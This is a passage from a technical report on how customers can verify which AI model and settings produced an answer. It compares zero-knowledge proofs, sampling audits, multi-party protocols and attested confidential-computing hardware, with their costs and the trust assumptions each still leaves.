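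These percentages probably overstate the increase for a reasoning model. According to 智东西, the comparison counted only vLLM's prefill, the stage in which the model reads existing text. The figures also suggest this, since 72 × 110 is about 7,900 tokens per second for each GPU. Karvonen and colleagues reported that generating new text is usually three to five times slower. If that ratio held here and the model had generated nearly all the tokens, the overhead would be between about 14 and 24, and proving 1% of replies would add 14% to 24%. Anthropic's test did not measure this, so a provider would have to compare the computation used for proving and generation on its own service.

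As with re-runs, a small random sample can reveal regular cheating. Suppose a service sends a million short replies a day and proves 1,000 of them, picked at random after they are sent. Proving them in batches of 24 takes about 2.6 hours on one H100. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, the sample would have an over 99.99% chance of including at least one of them. If it had done so for only 0.1%, the chance would be 63%.

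Finding such a reply is only useful if a failed proof indicates cheating. If an honest provider served the ordinary model and proved one token in each of 1,000 replies, the 6.8% mismatch between that model and the whole-number version would produce about 68 failures. The 10 replies from a cheaper model would be hard to pick out among them. Sampling works well only if the provider serves the whole-number version or the verifier accepts near misses, and accepting near misses would let some cheating through.

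### Long reasoning and other limits

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. Frontier models accept hundreds of thousands or millions. Ordinary questions with short answers can fit in 1,024 tokens, but the hidden reasoning of a current model often can't. OpenAI advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, over 24 times FlashProve's limit. The Gemini calls in the developer's complaint averaged about 6,900 reasoning tokens each, even at a low thinking level. Attestable's window could hold an average call like these, but not 25,000 tokens.

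Cutting the reasoning into pieces of 1,024 tokens wouldn't solve the problem. The model computes the 5,000th token from the 4,999 before it, so a proof that covered only the last 1,024 would apply to a different calculation, without the earlier text.

Attention also takes more work per token as the window grows. A standard design compares each token with itself and all earlier ones, so each attention unit makes 524,800 comparisons for a sequence of 1,024 tokens and about 312.5 million for one of 25,000. That is roughly 600 times as many comparisons for 24 times as many tokens. The rest of the work, including the products with the weights, grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. It is therefore not safe to use the speed of 110 tokens per second to estimate how long it would take to prove a long reasoning trace, and memory could run out before proving time became the problem.

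FlashProve also assumes greedy decoding, which means always taking the highest-scoring token. Most services draw tokens partly at random, so an honest reply may contain many tokens that didn't have the highest score. Even with greedy decoding, rounding can change the content of an answer. In one example from Anthropic, the ordinary model's answer gave a cooking time of seven minutes, while the whole-number model's answer gave eight. A strict check would reject the seven-minute answer, even though neither answer shows any tampering.

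The differences matter more when a proof covers the full reply. If the two versions of the model disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, a 10-token reply from the ordinary model would pass a strict check about half the time, and a 100-token reply would pass less than once in a thousand times. Real disagreements aren't independent, because they tend to occur where the model is unsure, but a long reply would still rarely pass.

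### Cheaper protocols with weaker guarantees

Some researchers have made proofs faster by giving up part of what a zero-knowledge proof guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider runs the model as usual and commits to the trace with a Merkle tree. The protocol then picks random paths from the output back through the layers to the input, and the provider opens only the values along those paths. Because the provider doesn't have to prove the rest of the calculation, proving time falls from minutes to milliseconds. The proofs are moderately larger than those of full proof systems.

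The method assumes that two models that behave differently also tend to produce different traces. A provider that ran the wrong model should therefore find it hard to invent a trace that looks right along paths it can't predict. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this tendency on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and on Llama-2-7B. The method also detected all their attempts to forge traces, which included adjusting the values step by step until they fitted, working backwards from the output, and swapping the final scores.

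The protocol is less sound than a full proof, which bounds the chance of success for any feasible attack. These experiments show only that particular attacks failed. The protocol may also miss an error that affects only a few values, because those values may lie off the chosen paths. Repeated checks partly compensate for these weaknesses. If each check had only a 10% chance of exposing a provider that always cheats, 50 independent checks would expose it with a probability of over 99%. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the protocol for audits with many queries and for providers that would face a penalty if caught. It is much less useful to a customer worried about one altered answer. The provider also has to reveal the opened values, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret.

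For clients that can pay two providers, the same paper includes a version of refereed delegation, the approach Arun and colleagues use in Verde. The number of rounds needed to settle a dispute grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's size. If each round halved the part in dispute, a calculation with a million steps would take about 20 rounds.

Verification can also take less work when it builds on a system that already keeps the customer's request secret from the provider. One such system, SIGMA, uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work on a request together but none of them can read it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes two protocols that use this secrecy to check the result. One of them, logit fingerprinting with noise, was about 15 times faster with SIGMA than the best zero-knowledge method for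 one forward pass of Llama-2-7B.

The protocols withstand many kinds of attack, but they don't give the same guarantees as a zero-knowledge proof. Secure multi-party computation is also much slower than ordinary inference, so the saving mainly benefits customers who would have used it for privacy anyway. Someone who only wants to know which model answered would have to accept that slowdown just to run the check.

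*Maverick* (September 2026), a protocol unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, is also designed to provide both privacy and verification. It delegates only the multiplication of matrices by lists of numbers, which makes up most of the arithmetic in generating a token. Steps such as softmax have to be done some other way, so the client probably has to take part in the calculation instead of just receiving a reply and a proof.

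*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that adds almost no server work to ordinary inference by using two servers. It hides the client's question from each server, and the client checks the answer with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA. With Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 MB instead of the 140 GB needed to run the model locally.

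The protocol works even if either server cheats, but not if the two collude. A client would have to find two companies it trusts not to collude, and it would have no protection if one secretly controlled the other. The protocol is also designed for open-weight models, so it can't help customers of a company that keeps its weights private.

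## Proofs that cover hidden reasoning and ordinary serving

FlashProve proves the computations of a version of a model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Most customers get their answers from a model that runs in floating-point arithmetic, picks tokens partly at random and reads a system prompt they never see. *FlashProve-Next*, the November 2026 preprint by Song, an independent researcher, is designed for such answers. Despite the name, it isn't an Anthropic project.

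The provider commits to the whole trace, including the hidden prompt and hidden reasoning, and saves work by proving only a random sample of it.

### What the provider commits to

Before it serves any requests, the provider publishes a single identifier that commits it to:

- the weights exactly as the chips store them, with their number formats;
- the hidden prompts and the templates that surround the user's text;
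- the rule for sampling tokens, with a secret key that generates the random draws;
- limits on how much its chips and software may round each calculation.

It also publishes a one-time proof that the commitment is well formed. For Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters, the commitment took 94 seconds and the proof took about an hour.

If the provider changes a hidden prompt, the identifier changes too. In April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt to cap the length of responses. If that prompt had been committed, customers would have seen that the configuration changed that day, though not what the line said. In the current version, the provider must also repeat the setup proof after every prompt change, which would be a burden for a company that often adjusts its prompts.

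Every later proof opens the whole hidden prompt inside the zero-knowledge calculation, so a swapped prompt fails every time, not just when the random sample includes it. Padding the prompt to a fixed length keeps its length secret too.

### Recording an ordinary run

The model then runs as usual. Small additions to the serving software copy intermediate values as the chip computes them, including the inputs to every matrix product and the values that attention keeps for later tokens. When the reply is finished, the provider combines these values into a Merkle tree.

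The model's committed design assigns each value one place in the tree. The check on the step that produces a value and the check on the step that uses it both read from that place, so the provider can't end layer 5 with one set of numbers and start layer 6 with another. Wang uses linked hashes for the same purpose in NanoZK, but measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, while GPT-2 has a width of 768.

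Song's first recorder made the chip wait while it copied data and cut the throughput of vLLM, the serving program, by 53% to 85%. A newer one, which copies in the background, cut throughput by 1% to 13% on a model with 4 billion parameters, depending on how many requests ran at once and how long they were. The system also needs more precise arithmetic for some sums, which slowed the smaller model by another 1% to 3%.

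### Allowing for rounding

For each sampled piece, the proof takes the recorded inputs, works out what one small step should have produced, and compares this with the recorded output. For nearly all values, the test is

|reference value − recorded value| ≤ permitted error

Storing a number in a common 16-bit format can change it by up to one part in 256, or about 0.4%. If the exact result is 100, a chip that is working correctly may record anything from about 99.6 to 100.4.

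Song's permitted error depends on the sizes of the terms as well as the result, and the proof calculates it separately for each step. A fixed percentage of the result would not work for every calculation. For example, the exact result of 1,000 − 999 is 1, but rounding each term by 0.4% could move the result by almost 8.

Each check starts from recorded inputs, so errors from earlier steps don't accumulate. When Song tried checking whole layers instead, the permitted error in Qwen3-0.6B was typically more than 10⁸⁷ times as large as the change the layer made, so almost anything would have passed. Checking smaller steps avoids this, but the provider has to record about seven times as many values.

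All 392,928 pieces of honest computation that Song tested from two small models stayed within the error limits, as did about 1.85 million pieces from five models on newer hardware. But an honest run failed under a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. The setting adds some partial sums at lower precision. For two types of matrix product in Qwen3-0.6B, it put 2,268 of 3,024 results outside the limits, some by a factor of 31. A provider has to commit to limits that match its actual settings, or it won't be able to prove its own honest answers.

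Such failures would also leak information about hidden values. Song calculates that even if only one honest reply in a million failed, someone could learn something about those values by sending about a million requests.

When Song substituted another small model or rounded the weights to 4 bits, the errors in the affected pieces were typically hundreds to tens of thousands of times the permitted amount.

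*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies similar limits to open-weight models. A challenger re-runs the model, and if the results differ by too much, the two sides narrow the dispute to one operation, as in Verde. The method added 0.3% to the response time of an 8-billion-parameter model. In tests on language models, worst-case rounding limits were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the errors measured on real chips. Up to 2.4% of attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded under the worst-case limits, and none succeeded under limits based on measurements. Song uses worst-case limits because measurement-based limits could reject an honestly computed answer to an unusual prompt.

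The final answer can be wrong even if every step stays within its limits. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) cites a mathematical result by Zamir, who built artificial networks in which small deviations in each layer steer the final output. Yao and colleagues found that permitted deviations did not naturally build up in the real models they tested. The danger for ordinary models is therefore probably small, but no theorem rules it out.

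### How many pieces to check

Random numbers derived from the commitments and the visible reply determine which pieces the provider must prove. Pieces that take more computation are more likely to be picked. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each pick has at least an even chance of exposing it, and the probability that k picks all miss is at most (½)ᵏ.

To reach Song's target of 2⁻⁴⁰ against 2⁶⁴ attempts, with half of that allowance kept for other kinds of error, k must meet the condition

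2⁶⁴ × (½)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹

The smallest k that satisfies this is 105. Song applies the test separately to the computation for reading the input, the computation for generating tokens, and the choice of tokens, for a total of 315 checks. With a single pool, a long prompt would hide problems in a short reply, because generation would be a small share of the computation (about 5% for a 10,000-token prompt and 500 generated tokens).

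Fewer checks are enough if the client or an auditor supplies the random number only after saving a fingerprint of the reply, because the provider then can't search in private for a favourable sample. Song uses 153 checks in this mode, with a weaker target of about one in a million.

Lim and Yong of TrueOpen, a company developing an inference network, also commit to all the states between parts of a model and prove a few parts. In a run of Llama-2-70B, they divided the model into 163 parts and proved five: the first, the last and three picked at random. Proving took 21 minutes, and checking took 46 seconds. But running the model in whole-number arithmetic took 13.5 hours for a sequence of at most eight tokens, and the proof does not hide the weights.

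The audit also sampled few parts. If one of the 161 middle parts had been wrong, the chance of checking it would have been 3 in 161, or 1.9%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

### Hidden reasoning inside the statement

Song's statement keeps the full sequence of tokens private. In the main test, this sequence had 152 tokens:

- 11 in a hidden system prompt;
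- 15 in the user's prompt;
- 116 in the hidden reasoning;
- 10 in the visible answer.

A customer would have seen 25 of them.

The proof treats the 126 generated tokens as one sequence and can check steps anywhere in it. For each step it checks, it takes the model's recorded final hidden state, recalculates the scores for the whole vocabulary, and applies the committed sampling rule and secret key. It then checks that an honest run could have produced the recorded token. These checks run inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier learns neither the token nor which step was checked.

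Other parts of the proof show that the sequence starts with the committed hidden prompt, contains the customer's request and ends with the visible answer. The provider therefore can't generate one set of reasoning and attach it to a different answer. The proven statement also includes the usage figures, so the number of reasoning tokens on the bill must match the trace. CoIn and PALACE could only check whether a count was plausible, whereas this proof ties the count to a committed model.

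The customer sends a new random number with every request, so the provider cannot return an old answer with its old, valid proof.

### Tying one turn to the next

To connect the turns of a conversation, Song adds a short public value called an anchor:

anchor = hash(model identifier, session, turn number, previous anchor, request, reply, hidden history, random number)

The hidden history includes the reasoning that later turns will need. On the next turn, the customer sends the encrypted history back. The new proof shows, without revealing the text, that this history matches the previous anchor and that the model received it in the form the committed rules require. If the provider's software dropped reasoning it was supposed to keep, much as the bug in Claude Code did, the provider could not produce a valid proof for that turn.

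To check a whole conversation, the customer verifies each turn's proof and confirms that the anchors connect. The customer must also keep the latest anchor, or the provider could go back to an earlier point in the conversation unnoticed.

### Measured cost

Song ran the 152-token test on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The model took 3.84 seconds to generate its reply, and the proof took 3,878 seconds, about 1,009 times as long. An ordinary processor then checked the proof in 12 seconds. The test was less strict than the full design because it followed each sampled piece through one further stage of the model instead of three.

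Later runs used a data-centre card with 84 GB of memory and a new method of proof:

| Run | Separate hidden reasoning | Random checks | Total proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, main test | 116 tokens | 315 | 3,878 seconds | 12 seconds | 150 MB |
| Qwen3-0.6B, later run | None | 153 | 570 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 8.4 MB |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 6 | 273 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 8.4 MB |

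The later run on the small model took about 103 times as long as inference. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier run's because the hardware, the number of checks and the method all changed. The model also reached its token limit before it finished reasoning, so the reply had no separate hidden part, and Song has not yet proved mathematically that the new method keeps everything secret. The earlier, slower run is therefore better evidence for hidden reasoning.

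The test on the 4-billion-parameter model shows that the method runs at that size, but six checks are far too few for the promised guarantee. Two of the six covered the choice of tokens, and if half the tokens had broken the sampling rule, both checks would have missed it a quarter of the time.

Song also reports a proof in 1.5 seconds for a model with 30 billion parameters. The proof covered only some of the matrix products and revealed the weights it used. It did not connect the calculation to the served reply, so it does not show that a full proof is possible at that size.

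In a separate test with 12 random checks, Song tried 13 kinds of cheating on the small model, including a changed hidden prompt, a changed reply, a shortened context and weights rounded to 4 bits. The verifier rejected all 13 and accepted the honest proof. This is good evidence that the verifier catches these kinds of cheating, although Song tried each only once.

No one has published a full proof for a long reasoning trace. Song estimates that a proof for a 32,000-token exchange would have to cover 5.2 to 6.6 billion values, about as many as the 5.25 billion measured in the 152-token test. That estimate may be too low, because Song's estimate for 4,000 tokens is only 3.3 to 3.5 billion, which is less than the number measured for the much shorter test.

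If proving a reply takes 103 times as much computation as generating it, proving 1% of replies would roughly double a provider's computing bill. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The provider commits to a few values for every request, but fewer than one request in 100,000 gets a full check. This slowed normal serving by less than 1%. A service with a million requests a day would run fewer than ten checks a day. If the provider used a cheaper model for 1% of requests and every check worked, ten checks a day would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such request within a month.

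Commercial services don't yet offer such proofs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, examined four vendors in September and found that none provided zero-knowledge proofs of inference. It rated the technique as still needing research and development. FlashProve and *FlashProve-Next* appeared two months later, but both are prototypes.

### What the guarantee leaves open

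With Song's default settings, a valid proof rules out deviations only if they affect at least half of the computation or half of the chosen tokens. A provider can lower that limit to 10%, but this takes 2,073 checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work. At that rate, the 152-token test would have taken about seven hours.

Even then, the check could easily miss one altered token. In the main test, each of the 126 generated tokens had about a 57% chance of being checked. If the model had generated 25,000 tokens, each token's chance would have been 0.4% with the default settings and 2.7% with the stricter ones.

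Rounding also leaves more room for missing computation in long conversations. In tests on Qwen3-4B, Song estimated that a provider could save at most 6% to 8% of the computation at 4,096 tokens, and 33% to 37% at 32,768, without exceeding the limits. Song wants providers to publish this figure for each model and length.

The proof also does not rule out that the model cut its own reasoning short. The customer can confirm that the provider applied the promised effort setting, but not that the model reasoned for as long as the problem needed.

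A proof of a model's answer, such as Claude's, would not cover a summary of its reasoning written by a different model. The provider would also have to commit to the summarising model and prove its output, and a reader would still have to judge whether the summary was accurate. Similarly, a proof can establish which search results a model received, but not whether they were true.

The current format also reveals the rough shape of a standard model, though Song wants to hide how large a model is and whether it is a mixture of experts. A format that suits all designs does not exist yet.

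### Opened traces and latent reasoning

If a provider agreed to open a committed trace, or a regulator required it, an auditor could read the hidden prompt and reasoning and confirm that nobody had edited them since the commitment. The auditor could also recount the tokens and compare the reasoning with the summary the customer received. These checks would not establish whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

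This works only if the provider has kept the trace. Lim and Yong point out that in their own system, a later and more complete audit needs the original data, but nothing requires the provider to store it. The intermediate values take up far more space than the text. Song's recorder copied 0.82 MB per token for the smallest model, so 25,000 tokens would fill about 20 GB. If the provider kept only the text, an auditor with the weights could recalculate the values, but they might not match the originals exactly.

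No published proof system appears to have been tested on a model with latent reasoning. Song's design can commit to hidden states that a model carries from step to step, but the rounding limits for recurrent layers, which update such states repeatedly, are still an open problem. The closest seems to be zkRNN, a proof system for recurrent networks, which also pass hidden states forward. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) says zkRNN proofs take milliseconds to verify, but the results don't show that the method would work for a large language model.

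*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes one newer design, in which a model revises a fixed set of latent states together over several rounds instead of producing them one after another. A full record would have to include every round.

An auditor who obtained such a record might not be able to read it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn-3.5B, the looped model built by Geiping and colleagues, by translating its hidden states into likely tokens after each loop. The study found no clear sign that intermediate results became prominent before the final answer, as they should have if the model worked through problems in stages. Extra loops also improved its score on school mathematics only slightly, and it remained far behind models that write out their steps. These results come from one model, and other ways of decoding might reveal more. For now, an auditor might be able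 to confirm that every number in a latent trace follows from the ones before it without being able to tell what reasoning those numbers represent.

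## Relying on attested hardware

Unlike proofs and re-runs, which check the numbers a model produced, attestation checks the machine. A chip reports which software it is running, and the user relies on that software to run the promised model and return its answer unaltered. This needs little extra computation. Recent tests on GPUs found slowdowns of about 1% to 20% in most cases, while FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. However, the user has to trust the companies that make the chips.

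The industry calls this technology confidential computing because it is mainly used to keep customers' data private from the company that runs the machine. Evidence about the model is a by-product, and some systems provide much less of it than others.

### Checking a machine from outside

Most current systems use a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system. The chip encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the owner of the computer can't read. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how the chip keeps track of what it loads. At each stage of start-up, it hashes the next piece of software and mixes the result into a running value called the measurement:

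new measurement = hash(old measurement, next component)

Suppose the firmware, operating system and inference program are numbered 5, 7 and 3. A toy hash multiplies the old measurement by 10, adds the component's number, squares the total and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Starting from zero, the measurement becomes 25, then 89, then 12. If someone replaced the inference program with one numbered 4, the final value would be 53. Software that loads later can update the measurement this way but can't reset it.

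The user's device can then check the machine before sending it anything:

1. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the TEE.
2. The device sends the machine a random number.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version, the public key and the random number.
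4. The device checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the chip maker.
5. It compares the measurement with the value published for the current release of the software.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the request with the public key and sends it.

The company running the machine can forward the encrypted request but can't read it. If the company replaced the public key with its own, the signature would no longer match the report.

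The random number shows that the report is new. The first version of Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, lacked this protection, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a December 2025 comparison of such systems. An attacker who had once extracted a machine's key could have reused the old report indefinitely. Meta has since fixed the problem.

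A machine with a GPU needs a second report, because the GPU is a separate device with its own memory and identity. In a system that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs, the verifier checks a signed report from each.

The reply comes back over the same encrypted channel, so the user knows it came from the attested software. A saved copy wouldn't convince anyone else, though, unless the software also signed the reply.

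### What has to be public

A matching measurement is useful only if someone independent knows what the measured software does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, recommends letting every party that relies on the software audit its source code, which for ordinary customers means publishing the code.

The chip measures the compiled program, and whoever compiled it could have added something that isn't in the source. A reproducible build removes this doubt, because anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file and can compare its hash with the published one. This is difficult because the provider typically compiles the program, puts it in a container and then packages the container for the TEE, and all three steps have to be reproducible. Even a single different time stamp in the file would change the hash. Where a reproducible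 build isn't possible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or rely on a third party to build it.

The provider also needs a public log of releases that it can add to but can't quietly edit. Without one, it could build a special version for one customer and show everyone else the normal one. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of its system for cloud AI requests, says Apple devices send data only to machines whose measurements appear in such a log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant updates are already available. A release could therefore be in use for weeks before outsiders can examine it, but Apple couldn't remove the log entry without detection.

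In December 2025, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds, and Google had published no source code for its system, according to *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference*. The security firm Trail of Bits rated Meta's lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem because changing one instruction could be enough to create a back door.

Gloria Z warns that command-line options, environment variables and feature flags can all change how a program behaves, so a measurement has to include every one that affects inference. For a reasoning model, these settings would include the hidden system prompt and the effort level. If the software read its prompt from an unmeasured file, a provider could add an instruction like the 100-word cap in Claude Code without changing the measurement.

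The measurement also describes the machine only as it started, so an attacker who later broke into the operating system could replace files without changing the measurement. Designers reduce this risk by leaving out remote logins, package managers and anything else the model doesn't need. Users' devices also have to stop accepting old releases with known flaws, or an attacker could start one and still pass the check.

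### Including the weights

The measured software may not identify the model at all. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader. It contains no weights, because anyone could extract secrets from a program that outsiders are allowed to inspect. The weights arrive separately in encrypted form:

1. The TEE sends its signed report to a key server.
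2. The key server compares the measurement with the approved value.
3. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only that TEE can use it.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights and loads the model.

Attested hardware can assure the model's owner that only approved software can open the weights. A customer can't tell from the attestation which weights the software opened, because the loader's measurement would be the same whether it ran a large model or a small one.

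To tell them apart, the loader would have to hash the weights and include the result in the signed report, or refuse weights that don't match a hash in its measured settings. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, has a suitable mechanism for the second approach. Its measurement covers a configuration file, and the first program to run enforces the file's requirements. The encrypted weights could also go inside the measured software image, an arrangement that NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows.

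The hash has to cover the model as it runs. If the loader hashed 16-bit weights and then rounded them to 4 bits, the hash would match the original model, but the answers would come from the rounded one. Gloria Z gives hashing too early as one way a hash can miss something important, and an unclear rule about the order of the values as another. If the hash ignored order, weights of 1, 2 and 3 would match weights of 3, 1 and 2, although the two models would behave differently.

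For a closed model, customers still need a reason to believe that the hash belongs to the named model. The commitments in proof systems have the same limit.

Attestation has an advantage for hidden reasoning because auditors can check the software that produced the reasoning without seeing or re-running the reasoning itself. This should hold for latent reasoning too. Gloria Z suggests that attested software could also record every run, and the computing resources it used, in a tamper-evident log. If the attested program counted reasoning tokens correctly, customers would have reason to trust the token count on their bill.

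### Slowdowns on current GPUs

NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts data and commands sent between the CPU and the GPU. The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost normal speed, so the slowdown depends mainly on how often the two communicate.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on one H100, a previous-generation chip, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Confidential mode increased the average wait for the first token by 21.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 27.8% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 normally. They suggest starting with 15% to 25% extra capacity, then testing with real traffic.

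Results for the newer B200 are better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each test twice on the same machine, once with confidential computing on and once with it off. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they describe their set-up in detail and also report poor results.

| Hardware | Workload | Loss of throughput |
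|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200 | Serving with patched software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |

The H100 paper gives its losses as 17.7% and 21.1% of the slower speed, while the table gives losses as percentages of the normal speed.

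Software explains much of the difference in how far confidential mode slows a model. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a simulated model that sent about 181 commands per token step, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software packed all the commands into a single submission, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. Standard serving software that doesn't do this can lose 30% to 40% of its speed.

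Asad and Grunseid found that the slowdown also shrank as models generated more text, and was too small to measure with a context of 32,000 tokens. This suits reasoning models, which often generate a lot of text.

### From one chip to many

A large model runs on several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. If those connections were unencrypted, someone could read or change the data passing between two attested chips. On the B200, NVIDIA's confidential mode also encrypts the links between GPUs in the same server. The load on these links explains why confidential mode slowed eight GPUs more than four. For MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs in confidential mode avoided much of this encryption and still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

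The largest model in these tests, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, fits in one server. A server with eight B200s has about 1,464 GB of usable memory (8 × 183 GB). A model with a trillion parameters stored in 16 bits needs 2,000 GB for its weights alone, so it has to span at least two servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current confidential computing as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take several terabytes.

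Google avoids this limit by using its own chips and network. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a chain of machines that check one another. A phone checks the first server, which runs in a TEE on an AMD processor. That server connects to others and eventually to the TPUs, Google's AI chips, that run Gemini. Each machine receives its credentials only after passing an attestation check.

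The phone relies on the first server to connect only to approved machines, and on Google to decide which machines to approve. It doesn't check the TPUs itself. This arrangement makes it practical to spread a model over many chips, but the user has the least direct evidence about the machines that run the inference.

### Three systems and what they reveal

Apple's system has the strongest published privacy protections of the three. The phone encrypts each request for a small group of machines, which delete the data once they have replied. Apple's staff have no remote login through which they could look at a request. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user, so an attacker who took over one machine couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it.

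Outsiders can also verify a good deal about the software from the public log and published programs. Apple gives researchers tools to run the software on a Mac, along with the source code for some security-critical parts. Outsiders can verify less about the model. The user's request specifies a model, and the weights on each machine have the same protection against tampering as the code. But the log that Apple promises contains measurements of code, which help show that the machine runs Apple's approved software. A user who wanted to know whether Apple had changed the weights last week would also need a public hash of the weights.

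Another limit is that Apple makes both the chips and the software. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits the guarantees to users. If Apple were dishonest, it could in principle certify a machine that misreported its software.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) partly addresses this concern. Some of Apple's newer models, built with technology from Google's Gemini, now run in Google's data centres on Intel processors and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. For components that could leak user data if an attacker compromised them, attestation now depends on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen or misused key isn't enough to forge it. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of the hardware in the fleet. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview. Apple alone still approves the software.

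Google similarly promises to delete data after the session, give administrators no access to it and hide users' addresses behind outside relays. Outsiders have less evidence to check, though. Google publishes hashes of the server programs before they handle any traffic, so it can't later deny having used a particular version. But a hash doesn't show what a program does, and Google's machines check one another against internal reference values that users don't see. At launch, Google listed outside inspection of the attestation evidence as a future step.

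For now, much of the assurance comes from a hired auditor. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 21 person-days reviewing the architecture and another 20 on the cryptography of the encrypted sessions and attestation, among other work. Such a review can find mistakes that no customer would notice, but customers can't use it to check which model answered them today.

The paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic describes a design, not a deployed service. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes Anthropic calling its version an early sketch. The design treats keeping customers' data private and keeping the weights secret as separate goals, and a company could choose to meet only one. For example, if a provider decrypts requests before passing them to the TEE, the weights may be safe, but the provider can read the requests.

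Much of the paper concerns the server that holds the key to the weights. If that server sits in an ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can change the access rules and decrypt the weights. Running the key server inside the TEE is safer but harder to implement. The most useful part of the design for customers is an optional feature that lets them confirm that the program handling their data is the inference system it is supposed to be. As with any general loader, this check would have to include a hash of the weights to identify the model.

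The same technology can also let customers run someone else's closed model on their own machines. In a reference design from NVIDIA, the weights arrive encrypted, and a key server releases the key only after checking the hardware and software. The customer controls the computer and can watch what goes in and out, but can't copy the model.

### Who the user still has to trust

Every attestation depends on the chip maker's keys. Gloria Z notes that anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, could sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. The user also has to trust firmware that often can't be inspected. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's encrypted service, says the service's own code is open source and reproducibly built. It adds that some of the firmware underneath is closed, so attestation can confirm the firmware's version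 and that it is genuine, but not that it is free of flaws.

Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some of these protections. The vendors mostly respond by limiting what they promise. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, AMD also excludes some attacks on memory from its threat model. Cohere describes deep physical access as a remaining risk.

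Apple plans for attackers with physical access. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, seals the server with a tamper switch, and checks it again on arrival. An outside observer monitors the process. Spreading requests across machines also limits what an attacker could gain from a compromised server that passed these checks.

The exclusions matter more for checking a provider than for privacy. A bank that rents a cloud machine mainly worries about a curious employee or an intruder, and locked cages and cameras help against both. A customer who suspects the provider of swapping models is worried about the company that owns the machines, controls the cages and can take as long as it likes. The vendors' warnings apply to the attacker this customer is most worried about. A large company would risk serious legal and commercial harm by tampering with its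 own hardware, so attestation is probably adequate for many everyday disputes, but it would be much weaker evidence between rival governments.

NVIDIA's list also includes a harmful program supplied by the model provider, and a program that logs its users' data. In both cases the attestation would be correct, and only someone who had examined the program would know there was a problem.

One long-term answer is to make the hardware easier to inspect. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for security chips, and some commercial products already use such designs. These designs cover only a small part of an AI server, and a buyer still can't easily confirm that a factory followed them.

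### Recording computation from outside

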